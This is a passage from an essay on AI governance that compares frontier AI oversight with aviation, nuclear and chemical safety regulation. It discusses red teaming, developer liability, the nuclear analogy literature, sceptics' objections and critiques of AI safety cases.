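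Random testing therefore provides little evidence about deliberate misuse. Companies instead use *red teams*, which are people or programs that attack the model to find weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to find weaknesses does not show that the risk is low, especially if the team had little time or access. Security rules for pathogens and nuclear material are a better precedent than crash statistics, because they are also designed to stop thieves. They control who gets access and require records of it, and AI developers can similarly check the identity of users who want help with sensitive work.

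Nuclear law also holds operators liable for harm that other people cause if the operator's security was inadequate, according to Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) in *Catastrophic Liability*. They argue that AI developers should likewise answer for misuse of their models. This principle is fair for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, where the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. It is harder to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls it.

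### Few companies, many users

The small number of leading developers makes frontier AI easier to supervise than the chemical industry. It also means that hospitals, banks and software companies may all build on the same model, so a weakness in it can affect them all at the same time.

Regulators' power to ground a product carries over to frontier AI only if important users have a fallback. Grounding the 737 MAX disrupted airlines around the world, but they had other aircraft and the rest of the industry kept flying. Suddenly withdrawing a widely used AI model might itself cause harm, and some customers would have no tested replacement. The power doesn't carry over at all to models whose weights have been downloaded, because nobody can recall every copy.

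Harm from AI can also be difficult to trace. Responsibility may lie with the company that trained the model, the one that built an application on it, the one that used the application, or the person who typed the request. Investigators of a plane crash have wreckage, two flight recorders and a short list of companies that could be responsible. An AI developer's logs can serve the same purpose as flight recorders, and may be more detailed, but they do not cover a downloaded model that a criminal runs on a private computer.

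If a victim can identify the developer, published standards may matter in court even if they are voluntary. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found the tug's owner at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer that ignored a well-known, inexpensive precaution could lose a case in the same way, even if its competitors had ignored it too. The argument is weaker for expensive precautions, which companies are most likely to skip.

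### The nuclear analogy

Researchers have drawn on nuclear history more than on any other precedent for severe AI risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. It sorts the works into four groups: early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

Hatz sets out several good points made by critics of the nuclear analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is useful almost everywhere. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI research, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. No AI event comparable to Hiroshima has persuaded governments to agree on the danger.

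Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful, because researchers learn something when they understand why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. For example, nuclear inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but they could not weigh software, so several researchers have proposed monitoring the specialised chips that train large models instead. The comparison between chips and uranium is also limited, because chips give off no radiation and a thief can copy a finished model without owning many chips.

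In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, rivals will likewise not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. According to another, spies got secrets out of the wartime bomb project despite its tight security, so an AI company should not count on keeping its advances secret long enough to finish its safety work.

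The papers on domestic safety are the newest and most optimistic group. They generally propose a public regulator with deep technical knowledge that monitors a model from development onwards. Some would divide the work, with private auditors checking a company's management and security while public officials test the most dangerous abilities. That division fits the evidence from Gujarat, where private auditors reported truthfully once the plants no longer chose and paid them.

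Hatz argues persuasively that the differences between nuclear technology and AI can teach something, but we cannot tell from her review how often the analogy helps. She included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so researchers who found the comparison useless were unlikely to be in the sample. She also counts it as a benefit that the analogy makes ambitious proposals seem more thinkable, but a misleading analogy could do that equally well.

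### The sceptics' best case

A sceptic can accept that AI is dangerous and still object that aviation and nuclear power became safe through knowledge that AI developers lack and won't gain by copying those industries' paperwork. Aircraft engineers can trust their calculations because they understand how metal cracks, have tested each part, and can compare their predictions with the record of an enormous number of flights. They learned much of this from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. AI developers cannot plan to learn this way if they fear a single irreversible catastrophe.

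An AI developer could file a safety case and a risk estimate, as an aircraft manufacturer does, while knowing far less about its product. Officials might then approve a model that they would have treated warily without the documents. The RAF's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, but one still crashed in 2006, killing everyone on board. Mistaken restrictions could also do wider harm in AI than in nuclear power. A bad rule about a reactor valve affects only reactors, but a bad restriction on a general-purpose model could hold back medicine and teaching along with weapons.

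This is a convincing argument against certificates and precise risk figures for today's models. It is much weaker against inspectors, permits for experiments, incident reports and the power to order a shutdown, none of which requires anyone to prove that a model is safe. Congress sent inspectors onto steamboats long before engineers could calculate how a boiler would fail. The argument also undermines companies' own assurances, because if nobody knows enough to certify a model, neither does its developer.

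### What AI safety cases have left out

Specialists in older industries instead complain that AI researchers have borrowed too little. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, examined the growing literature on safety cases for frontier AI. Proponents justify the method by pointing to its long use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification works only if the AI versions keep the features that made the method useful in those industries.

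One major criticism of AI safety cases is that developers start them too late. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until they retire the equipment. Most AI safety cases concern the decision to release a finished model, and developers tend to argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong with it. Aircraft engine makers also test their engines before selling them, for example by firing birds into them, but these tests are only one part of the safety case. The engines are safe mainly because of decisions their designers made years earlier.

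They also found that some AI safety cases go straight from a claim to a test result without explaining why the result supports the claim. One did this for the claim that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Others mix safety with security, which engineers have usually kept apart because accidents and attacks call for different kinds of analysis. Some AI researchers have suggested adding "risk cases", the term Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod accident. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected the idea.

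They are academics in safety assurance, so they have some stake in the value of their methods, but they do not claim that everything will transfer. Mathematical proofs of correctness will probably be hard to apply to neural networks of this size. Hazard logs, which record each danger and who is responsible for it, should transfer easily. They also expect the British test of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable to help, which seems too hopeful. As they acknowledge, even a tiny chance of human extinction appears to carry unlimited harm. If so, no precaution would be grossly disproportionate, and a developer could not use the test to decide when it had done enough.

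Their criticism about timing is the most useful because developers could act on it now. Safety engineers try to remove a hazard before they add protection against it. For biological weapons, that would mean leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which the developer has to decide long before release. Feakins and colleagues doubt that anyone could remove all of it from such huge collections of text, though Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. If the safety case started with the choice of data, the developer would have to say whether filtering had worked for its own model. A case written just before release can only describe the filters added after training, which attackers have repeatedly found ways around.
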